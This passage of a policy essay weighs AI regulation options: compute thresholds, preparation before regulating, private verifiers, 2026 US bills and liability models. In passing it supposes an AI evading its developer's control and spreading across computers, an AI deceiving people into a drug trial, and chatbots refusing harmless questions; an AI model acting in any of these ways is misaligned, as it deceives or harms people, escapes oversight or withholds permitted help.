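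The closest precedent for AI is American export controls on supercomputers, which were meant to stop other countries from using them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994 and, after several more increases, to 85,000 million in 2000. By then, anyone could exceed any limit by linking many cheaper computers together, but the government kept defining supercomputers by operations per second until 2006. The controls restricted American sales without reliably keeping computing power from adversaries.

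Countries can also exploit gaps in a treaty's definitions. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never legally "in orbit". A 1979 agreement included a ban on such missiles. An agreement to limit AI chips would also need definitions, and its members would have similar reasons to look for gaps.

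Winter and Bullock do not conclude that governments should stop making rules. They recommend stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether it still works, and letting agencies update it quickly. They admit that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

### Whether bad rules last

A bad rule does much more damage if nobody can remove it. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive computer systems. In 1996 it extended the law to nearly every computer connected to the internet. As Dickinson describes, the law also punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", so under a broad reading, an employee who checked personal email at work could be prosecuted. The Supreme Court rejected this reading only in 2021, by six votes to three.

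American agencies also find their own rules hard to change. They have to analyse costs and benefits, consult the public and prepare for lawsuits, so they often avoid reopening a rule. AI changes so fast that a rule may be out of date before it takes effect.

The EU's experience supports only part of this argument. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems, and by October 2026 they had published one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). This is strong evidence that the EU had promised more detailed rules than it could write. But the EU amended the Act about two years after publishing it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to inspect companies and penalise continuing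 violations.

An agency can move even faster. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned its chips to fall within the limits. Winter and Bullock recount that a year later the department banned the redesigned chips, under a rule that took effect less than a week after it was announced.

Governments seem to fix rules fastest when the rules hurt a well-organised industry, as in Nevada and the EU, or when an agency can act alone on something it considers urgent, as with the chips. The computer fraud law mostly threatened scattered individuals, and it took 25 years to fix. Companies would probably fight an AI rule that was too strict soon after it took effect. A rule that was too lax about catastrophic risk might last much longer, since few people would notice the problem until something went wrong.

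### Thresholds on training compute

Many AI rules depend on how much computation a company used to train a model. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10²⁶ calculations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Amodei's proposal for a licensing agency also uses a threshold.

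Training compute had advantages as a proxy for danger. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the amount of computation and data used to train it. Officials could therefore estimate roughly how capable a model would be before it was trained. Training the largest models required so many chips and so much energy that only a few companies could do it, and governments could find those companies by tracking these resources. Rules based on training compute therefore spared small developers and ordinary users.

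The main alternative to a compute threshold is to test each model for dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute as the primary threshold because tests cannot find failures that nobody has thought of. Companies also know how much computation they plan to use before they start training a model, so a government can intervene early.

Several developments have since weakened the link between training compute and danger. The most predictable is that better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous capability that took 10²⁵ calculations in 2023 would take between about 5 × 10¹⁹ and 4 × 10²³ three years later. A threshold that caught the original model would miss later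 models that were equally dangerous.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. This is called inference scaling, because inference means running a trained model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ training calculations if the model answered in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it used much more computation for each answer. The EU and US thresholds did not cover this extra computation, or the software around a model, such as tools and long-term memory, that can turn a fairly weak model into a powerful agent.

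Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's outputs, causes a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions that researchers have produced highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from the best models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the EU's compute total does include fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) and the generation of artificial training data. The US order did not say whether fine-tuning counted.

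All this makes it unclear whether to raise or lower the threshold. If officials want to cover only the few most advanced models, they have to raise it as companies train ever larger ones. But if they want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower it as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both goals for long. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

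The European Commission can change the figure without new legislation. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although governments and experts had asked for an update and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, saw this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market.

An outdated threshold is usually just ineffective, but it makes AI more dangerous if officials and the public assume that models below it are safe, or if it leads developers to build smaller models, which thieves can copy and run more easily. The effect on model size is probably small in the EU, because the duties it imposes are light compared with the commercial value of a very large model. The effect would be larger under a licensing system that could delay a release by a year.

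The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk in other ways, including by a decision of the Commission. Caputo expects the numerical threshold to matter more in practice, because officials can use it to decide where to look when many companies are building capable models. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve closer examination, and Winter and Bullock think a scheme like the US order almost certainly needs a proxy of this kind. The criticism therefore applies mainly to fixed thresholds used on their own.

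Missing a dangerous model is more worrying for a ban than for a disclosure law, because the ban may then have failed at its only purpose, while the disclosure law leaves the public without a report. Barnett, who supports an international limit on training, accepts that compute-based controls would probably become unworkable if somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. The proposed limit therefore includes restrictions on research into more efficient training. Enforcing those restrictions could involve tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, which requires far more skill from officials than counting chips.

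### Comparing governments with companies

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, accuses supporters of regulation of making Demsetz's "grass is greener" mistake. According to Zhang, they show that AI companies chase profits and neglect some risks, then recommend licences or audits without showing that governments would handle those risks better. Zhang thinks governments often would not, because they lack expertise, gather information poorly and react slowly.

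The essay also finds examples in AI policy of the other errors Demsetz described. China's rules for generative AI forbid so many outputs that, in Zhang's view, no chatbot could avoid them all. Companies respond by making their chatbots refuse harmless questions, a drawback that the regulators overlooked. Other proposals would require AI systems to tell the truth or explain their decisions to a standard that people don't meet either.

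Zhang is right that the failings of companies do not show that governments would do better. But the essay does not challenge the conclusion of any specific proposal, and its case for companies is thin. Zhang argues that companies under enough market pressure will keep making their systems safer voluntarily, especially where users can see the improvement. That is plausible for a chatbot that invents facts, since annoyed customers can leave. But customers cannot see whether a model slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe, and most of the people at risk are not customers.

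The standard of proof in *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has a similar problem. The paper says regulators should demonstrate a substantial and usually systemic problem, define the result they want, and list and rank the alternatives. It warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking and argues that market pressure on companies tends to be faster and more finely adjusted than government rules.

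The four steps are close to the outcome test, and supporters of a licensing law should be able to complete them. But CEI does not accept "a few isolated examples" as proof, and there are no examples of a catastrophe that has never happened. Governments have to rely on near misses, experiments and forecasts to assess such risks. CEI partly allows for this, since it accepts that existential risks may need more aggressive measures than ordinary ones.

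One commenter replying to *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* argued that regulatory capture is a problem only because people trust the industry less than the government, so it is a reason to want a better government rather than to leave the industry in charge. This overlooks that a captured agency can be worse than none, but critics of regulation still have to say who would protect the public instead.

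### Whether "no regulation" can last

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, argues that waiting could make later action impossible, whereas critics often treat inaction as a choice that a government can revisit. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The leading models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a company released a catastrophically dangerous model, no government could be confident of removing every copy.

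Chips may also spread to places where governments cannot find them, and people may come to depend on AI so heavily that voters oppose any limits. Barnett considers both difficult to reverse, and more efficient training methods and the release of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody can tell when control will be lost, he recommends preparing early, while the burden is fairly small.

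Inaction may not last politically, and some of the evidence for this comes from the critics themselves. Dickinson describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, come to fear it and then demand laws against it. If that is right, a government that does nothing now may end up with a law written in a panic after an accident. In one of 1a3orn's stories, a hit film about AI killing everyone leads the United States to shut down its AI companies, and development moves abroad. A mediocre law passed calmly might be better than one passed in a panic, even for someone who would prefer no law.

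But a bad early law can also limit what governments can do later. Legislators might decide they had dealt with AI and move on, or officials might spend years defending a threshold that no longer measured anything useful. Barnett's argument supports measures that keep later choices open, such as recording where the chips are. It gives much less support to a detailed licensing code, which would be more likely to contain mistakes and harder to abandon.

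## The case for limited powers and less demanding tools

Even a government with few experts can record where AI chips are or make companies report accidents. A third group in the dispute bases its policy on tools like these. Its members accept much of the criticism of regulators, including that they know too little and act too slowly, but still want the state to intervene, using the powers that these weaknesses affect least. Some want governments to build expertise before regulating heavily, and others want private regulators to do the technical work. Several bills before the US Congress instead try to limit the harm officials can do when they make a wrong decision.

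### Two kinds of mistake

An official who decides whether a company may release a model can block a safe one or approve a dangerous one. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other, unless officials get better at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, so it blocks 8 dangerous models and 99 safe ones. If each wrongly blocked model costs the public $20 billion and each dangerous one would do $1 trillion of damage, the agency prevents $8 trillion of harm at a cost of about $2 trillion, even though more than nine in ten of the models it blocks are harmless. If it flagged half of the safe models, the cost would rise to $9.9 trillion and the public would be better off without the agency.

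Officials may not weigh these harms as the public would. Drug regulators lean towards blocking, but an AI agency might lean towards approval, because a company with a blocked model would complain to newspapers and senators, while a dangerous model might run for months before anyone noticed.

A weak agency will often make no decision because it is short of staff or still waiting for information. The weaker the agency, the more the outcome depends on the law's default. If companies need a license before they can release a model, inaction blocks safe and dangerous models alike, but if they can release one unless an official objects, inaction lets them all through.

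### Preparing before regulating

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to govern them. The third is that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late.

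In a preview version of the essay, Winter and Bullock also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The published argument doesn't depend on that assumption, although they still prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm in the long run. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can therefore accept their case for preparation, but has less reason to accept their advice against strict rules now.

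The assumption that oversight is inevitable is mainly a reply to people who want no oversight. Winter and Bullock agree with libertarians that governments overregulated nuclear power, and they think the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. But hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to national security as those weapons, the state will step in whatever economists advise, and an unprepared state may do so harshly and badly. AI companies would then also be better off with competent officials. This argument won't persuade someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology.

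Winter and Bullock's first priority is information, because it costs little to collect and improves almost any later decision. They distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information for academics and campaigners to study, from reporting rules, which make companies send more sensitive material to a government office that can keep it secret. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule on safety tests and protection against theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

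Once these duties work, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits of whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They also want a federal law to protect whistleblowers. California's specific protection for disclosing catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job includes managing those risks. Other employees might learn of a danger that breaks no law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

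The state also needs people who can understand what it collects. Private pay for AI researchers can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, so Winter and Bullock suggest faster hiring and a reserve of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. Bullock (2026) points to the early success of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Officials would practise by testing models themselves and write security standards to help companies protect their models from foreign spies.

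Where rules are necessary, the essay recommends ones that officials can change quickly. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its advanced reasoning system. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to correct that threshold, whereas an agency could have updated it much faster. Governments could also pass rules that take effect only if something specific happens, such as a model showing a dangerous ability.

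Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay its cost many times over. This is a good answer to complaints about the budget, but it is less helpful on whether governments can buy the expertise they lack, since experts are scarce and most of them already work for the companies.

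### Whether the preparation would come too late

Preparation is better than immediate regulation only if the warning arrives in time. Suppose unregulated AI causes a loss of 100 if the technology proves dangerous and no loss if it proves harmless. A strict licensing law would reduce the loss to 40 in the dangerous case but cause a loss of 20 in the harmless one. Preparation causes a loss of 1 and lets the government hold off on the licensing law unless it proves necessary.

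If there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 24 from licensing now and 20 from never regulating. Preparing has an expected loss of 9 if the warning always comes in time and 15 if it comes too late half the time, so it is the best choice in either case. If the chance of danger is 50%, licensing now has an expected loss of 30, and preparing is better only if the chance of a late warning is below 30%. People who disagree about Winter and Bullock's strategy may therefore agree about how governments work and differ only on how likely the danger is and how suddenly it would appear.

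Timing is a serious problem for the strategy. Its fourth assumption is that institutions take years to build, but Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the next 6 to 12 months. Winter and Bullock would reply that a government forced into a last-minute emergency programme will still manage it better with some expertise than with none. This is probably right and is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify putting off other measures.

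They also tell supporters of stricter rules to back these measures anyway, since an international ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Supporters of a ban lose nothing unless legislators treat a reporting law as sufficient.

Somebody also has to decide when the preparation is over. One reader of Bullock's article thought this decision would be harder than building the capacity, and the article gives no test for making it. Companies would have strong reasons to argue that the preparation was not yet over. Another reader doubted that the United States could build a stable expert agency at all. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which had handled much of the country's technology regulation. The president can now remove its commissioners at will.

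Libertarians worry, by contrast, that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock admits that nobody can promise they won't. But safety reports and whistleblower protections give a government little to abuse, and he and Winter chose to leave wider emergency powers off their list. They had in mind the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which, as they see it, officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, though, the same officials might need to take very similar action against a company.

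### Private regulators

A state that cannot hire enough experts could let other organisations do the technical work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would set the goals, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private regulators would work out how to meet them and apply for a licence. AI companies would buy regulation from the licensed regulator of their choice, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the goals.

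Unlike a government agency, a private regulator is supposed to have a competitive reason to keep up with the technology, since it can win customers with a cheaper or more accurate test. It can also pay market salaries. Officials would need to state the goal precisely enough to measure and to tell good regulators from bad ones, but they would no longer need to know how to test a model for a dangerous ability.

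Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. He thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and would be a poor choice for political reasons as well. His scheme works as follows:

1. The legislature passes a law under which the government can authorise private governance bodies, as many as it sees fit.
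2. Each body chooses its own technical standards and its own methods of checking compliance, and the bodies compete on cost and quality.
3. An AI company may accept the oversight of one of these bodies, or stay out and remain under existing law.
4. The body checks whether the company meets a heightened standard of care and, if so, certifies it.
5. A certified company gains protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
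6. The government continues to oversee the bodies and can withdraw its authorisation from a bad one.

Ball would certify companies rather than individual models. Companies now change their models almost weekly, so it is often unclear when one model ends and another begins. A body that oversees the whole company can also examine its internal models, security and research practices. The frontier developers are few and easy to find, which makes this practical without a large new bureaucracy.

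The legal protection has to be worth more to a company than the cost of certification. If a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $300 million a year, it will probably refuse a standard that costs $500 million to meet, unless certification also brings it customers. The certifying bodies therefore cannot set standards that cost much more to meet than the protection is worth, even when a stricter standard would benefit the public. The most careless company can also stay out and face ordinary liability law, which works poorly for harms larger than the company can pay for.

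Both proposals still depend on a capable government office. Winter and Bullock support private governance, but they point out that someone must license the private regulators and remove the bad ones. A group of companies might write better safety standards than any agency, but it would have no legal power over members that broke them or rivals that never joined.

### How American bills limit official error

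Members of Congress proposed several frontier AI bills in 2026. None had passed by December, but they show how a legislature can write a law for officials it does not fully trust.

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November, would require government reviews, whereas President Trump's executive order of June made them voluntary. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, access to each covered model before release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and companies would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the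 model anyway.

This deadline protects companies against a slow agency, but it doesn't help catch dangerous models. If developers submitted 20 models in a year and the NSA had staff to review only 12 in time, the other 8 would be released without review. The NSA could reduce the danger by starting with the most capable models. The deadline also gives little protection against bad judgement, because an agency running out of time could send a long list of excessive demands on the last day.

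Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder for officials to stop an AI model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

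The judge and the high threshold guard against blocking a safe model. They also protect companies that officials want to punish. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection, since Washington forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. But these safeguards also make it more likely that a dangerous model will be allowed to run. A judge can act within hours in an emergency, but only after the department has gathered enough evidence to persuade someone who is unlikely to be an AI expert. If an AI system were already spreading through other companies' computers, even a day's delay could matter.

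The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican and Democratic members introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a preliminary judgement that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Any dispute over the suspension would be settled afterwards. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time.

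The bill then limits how long a mistake can last. The first order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must publish a written finding, which lasts 90 days, and make a new finding for each renewal. The company can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence, but the Secretary also decides the outcome, even if another officer conducts the hearing. Courts cannot review the first order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A wrongly suspended company could therefore lose about six weeks before a judge heard its case.

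Both bills set the same threshold for the size of a catastrophe, but the FRONTIER Act may cover more cases. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that a 1% chance of a disaster next year already qualifies. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge might well find that danger not imminent. In the earlier example of a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss, a delay was worthwhile under the outcome test, but a strict reading of "imminent" would rule it out. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

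The FRONTIER Act also makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This closes one route to abuse, but a hostile government could still act against a company on other grounds, such as procurement rules. The bill gives little protection against a government that itself becomes dangerous through its use of AI, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

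The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training made it possible to build dangerous models below the threshold, the bill would not cover them, and officials who noticed would have to ask Congress for a new law.

The same sponsors had published a broader draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which comes closer to Winter and Bullock's advice. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also require large developers to report serious incidents. Measures like these could reduce both kinds of mistake, because they help officials tell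 safe models from dangerous ones.

The June draft also limits the damage if Congress gets the rules wrong. It would block state laws on the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). If the federal rules failed, the states could then try again. The FRONTIER Act blocks a narrower set of state rules, on transparency, audits and incident reports, but with no end date. It also leaves out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers across the industry, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* considered the best part of that draft. Without them, officials may never hear about dangers that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

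Winter and Bullock advise Congress to override state laws only when a federal replacement is ready. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the FRONTIER Act is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would give large developers a year to publish the safety frameworks it requires, but it does not delay its limits on the states. California's requirement that developers publish a framework could therefore lapse up to a year before the federal requirement began.

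Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Washington could also block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An official who knows little about AI has an easier task when the company must produce the evidence, and a company that cannot explain its precautions probably deserves a closer look. But the official still has to recognise a bad explanation that the company has written to persuade.

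### When somebody else does the checking

The FRONTIER Act relies on private experts for routine supervision. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months, and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent danger. The bill doesn't require a favourable report before release, so a verifier's mistake would not by itself block a safe model.

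A verifier has commercial reasons to be lenient. Only a handful of developers are large enough to need one, and they choose whom to hire. A verifier with a contract like Accenture's $1 billion deal with Anthropic has a lot to lose by being strict. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payments that depend on the result of an evaluation, but a developer could still hire a different verifier next time.

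The FRONTIER Act discourages leniency by threatening the verifier's licence. The Commerce Department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat works only if officials notice the problem before it leads to a catastrophe. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, apart from cases of wilful misconduct, so it would have to rely mainly on verifiers' fear of losing their licences. Congress could weaken the incentive to be lenient by letting the department assign verifiers to developers.

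The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly delegated checking can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, authorised Boeing employees to do much of its checking. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of the authorised employees had known of safety concerns and not told the FAA.

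An AI verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than those employees. It would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold bad findings from the government. Officials could also order another assessment to check the verifier's findings, but they would need to know when to ask for one. The FAA missed the danger despite decades of experience with aircraft, and the new AI office would have no experience when it started.

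AI verifiers also have fewer reliable tests than aircraft inspectors. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on outside audits and tests for severe risks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the methods for these do not yet exist. Without such methods, even an honest and independent verifier may approve a dangerous model. Campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) have asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and government safety standards. Government standards would stop companies from choosing an easy standard, but officials would face the same shortage of reliable tests.

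The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its rules for licensing verifiers. Developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could take another six months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, that report might not arrive until early 2029. The Secretary could use the emergency power from the start, but would have no verifier's findings to draw on before that report arrived.

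## When an imperfect regulator beats none: the economic models

The bills before Congress limit what officials may do because officials might increase the danger. A few quantities determine how much this should worry a government.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% without a rule. A proposed rule has a 30% chance of working, which would cut the risk to 3%. It has a 50% chance of making no difference and a 20% chance of backfiring, which would raise the risk to 6%. The expected risk with the rule is:

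0.3 × 3% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 6% = 4.6%

The rule lowers the expected risk by 0.4 percentage points, even though it will probably fail. If a backfire would raise the risk to 8% instead of 6%, the expected risk is 5%, the same as without the rule. The rule also brings no gain if a backfire still raises the risk to 6% but is twice as likely as success, for example 40% versus 20%.

In general, a rule lowers expected risk if the chance that it succeeds times the size of the reduction is greater than the chance that it backfires times the size of the increase. The chance that the rule does nothing does not enter this comparison. Evidence that most rules achieve nothing therefore doesn't show that the next one would raise the risk, although a useless rule still costs money.

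If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, lowering its probability by 0.4 percentage points is worth $40 billion. If companies spend $10 billion on compliance and the public loses $20 billion because useful products arrive late, the rule still has a net benefit of $10 billion. If those costs came to more than $40 billion, or if the delay also led to many deaths, the government should drop the rule.

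Repealing rules that backfire would lower the expected risk. In the 8% case, a government that caught half of all backfires in time would reduce it to 4.7%. But it is hard to notice that the chance of something that has never happened has risen from 5% to 8%.

Nobody can measure these probabilities directly for AI, but economists have studied the related question of what makes a flawed regulator do better or worse than the alternatives.

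### Shavell: lawsuits or safety standards

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares two ways of making companies careful. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, while regulation requires it to meet a safety standard before it can operate.

In the model, published in 1984, each company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h, which differs from company to company. The ideal amount of care minimises the sum of spending on care and expected harm, x + p(x)h.

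In this simple form of the knowledge problem, the regulator knows how h varies across the industry but not each company's h, so it must set one standard for everybody. The best standard is the level of care that would suit a company of average dangerousness. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

Under liability, each company knows the harm h it could cause but may not have to pay for all of it. If victims sue with probability q and the company has assets y, it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). The company therefore ignores any harm beyond its assets and discounts the rest by the chance that nobody sues.

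In Shavell's example, the harm from an accident is uniformly distributed between $10,000 and $100,000. If the government uses regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows how the results change with companies' assets and the chance of a lawsuit.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard if used together |
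|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, using both regulation and liability is better than using either alone. The regulatory standard can be low because the threat of lawsuits leads most companies to do more than the standard requires. In the third case, the threat is so weak that liability adds nothing to regulation.

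The threat of a lawsuit would be much weaker still for an AI catastrophe. In the earlier testing example, the $500 billion company that risked a $10 trillion disaster would have at most 5% of the incentive it should have, even if a lawsuit were certain. For comparison, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) gives an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Much smaller harms can exceed a start-up's assets, a problem that *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes among companies that sell AI legal advice.

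Two other features of the model favour regulating frontier developers. A uniform standard does less damage when companies are alike, and the few companies that build frontier models use broadly similar methods. Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies don't. If the danger is much greater than companies believe, regulation works better than liability, because liability deters only people who expect to cause harm. For instance, an intelligence agency might know more about foreign plans to steal a developer's models than the developer does.

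Other considerations favour liability. Developers usually know their own models better than officials do. Liability also saves administrative costs, as Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to inspect companies that would never have hurt anybody.

The regulator in Shavell's model doesn't know how dangerous each company is, but it knows the average danger, wants to minimise total costs, and picks the best standard it can. Such a regulator would not adopt a standard that made accidents more likely. The model therefore shows that ignorance about individual companies is not enough to rule out regulation, but it doesn't show whether a captured or badly mistaken agency would be better than none.

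### Making AI companies pay for harm

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks liability should be the main way to govern AI. Ball calls tort law, which covers compensation for harm, America's default governance mechanism for frontier AI. But Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article, that victims currently have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

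*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes holding developers strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. American law already applies this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Courts would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that few judges understand. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence law mostly rewards them for using established ones.

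Strict liability alone doesn't solve Shavell's problem of harms too large for companies to pay for, so Weil proposes making them pay for near misses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss from that risk would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

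The jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is very difficult. Weil replies that a regulator has to make a similar estimate, at least implicitly, and has to make it before the system has failed in an informative way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks liability needs more expertise than licensing does.

A more serious problem is that the $2 billion award covers the whole expected loss only if every such use of AI ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect on a company's decisions. American courts might refuse to award even $2 billion. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm; this one would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

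The proposal also depends on warning shots, which are small failures that reveal a larger danger. Weil accepts that it would work badly if a catastrophe came without them. A company might also train its models to avoid small, visible failures without making a catastrophe less likely. To prevent this, Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. A court would then have to work out which precautions reduce both risks, which takes much of the expertise that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

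Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous abilities. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release its model. The requirement is close to a licence, except that an insurer with its own money at stake decides. Weil admits that the requirement is partly regulation.

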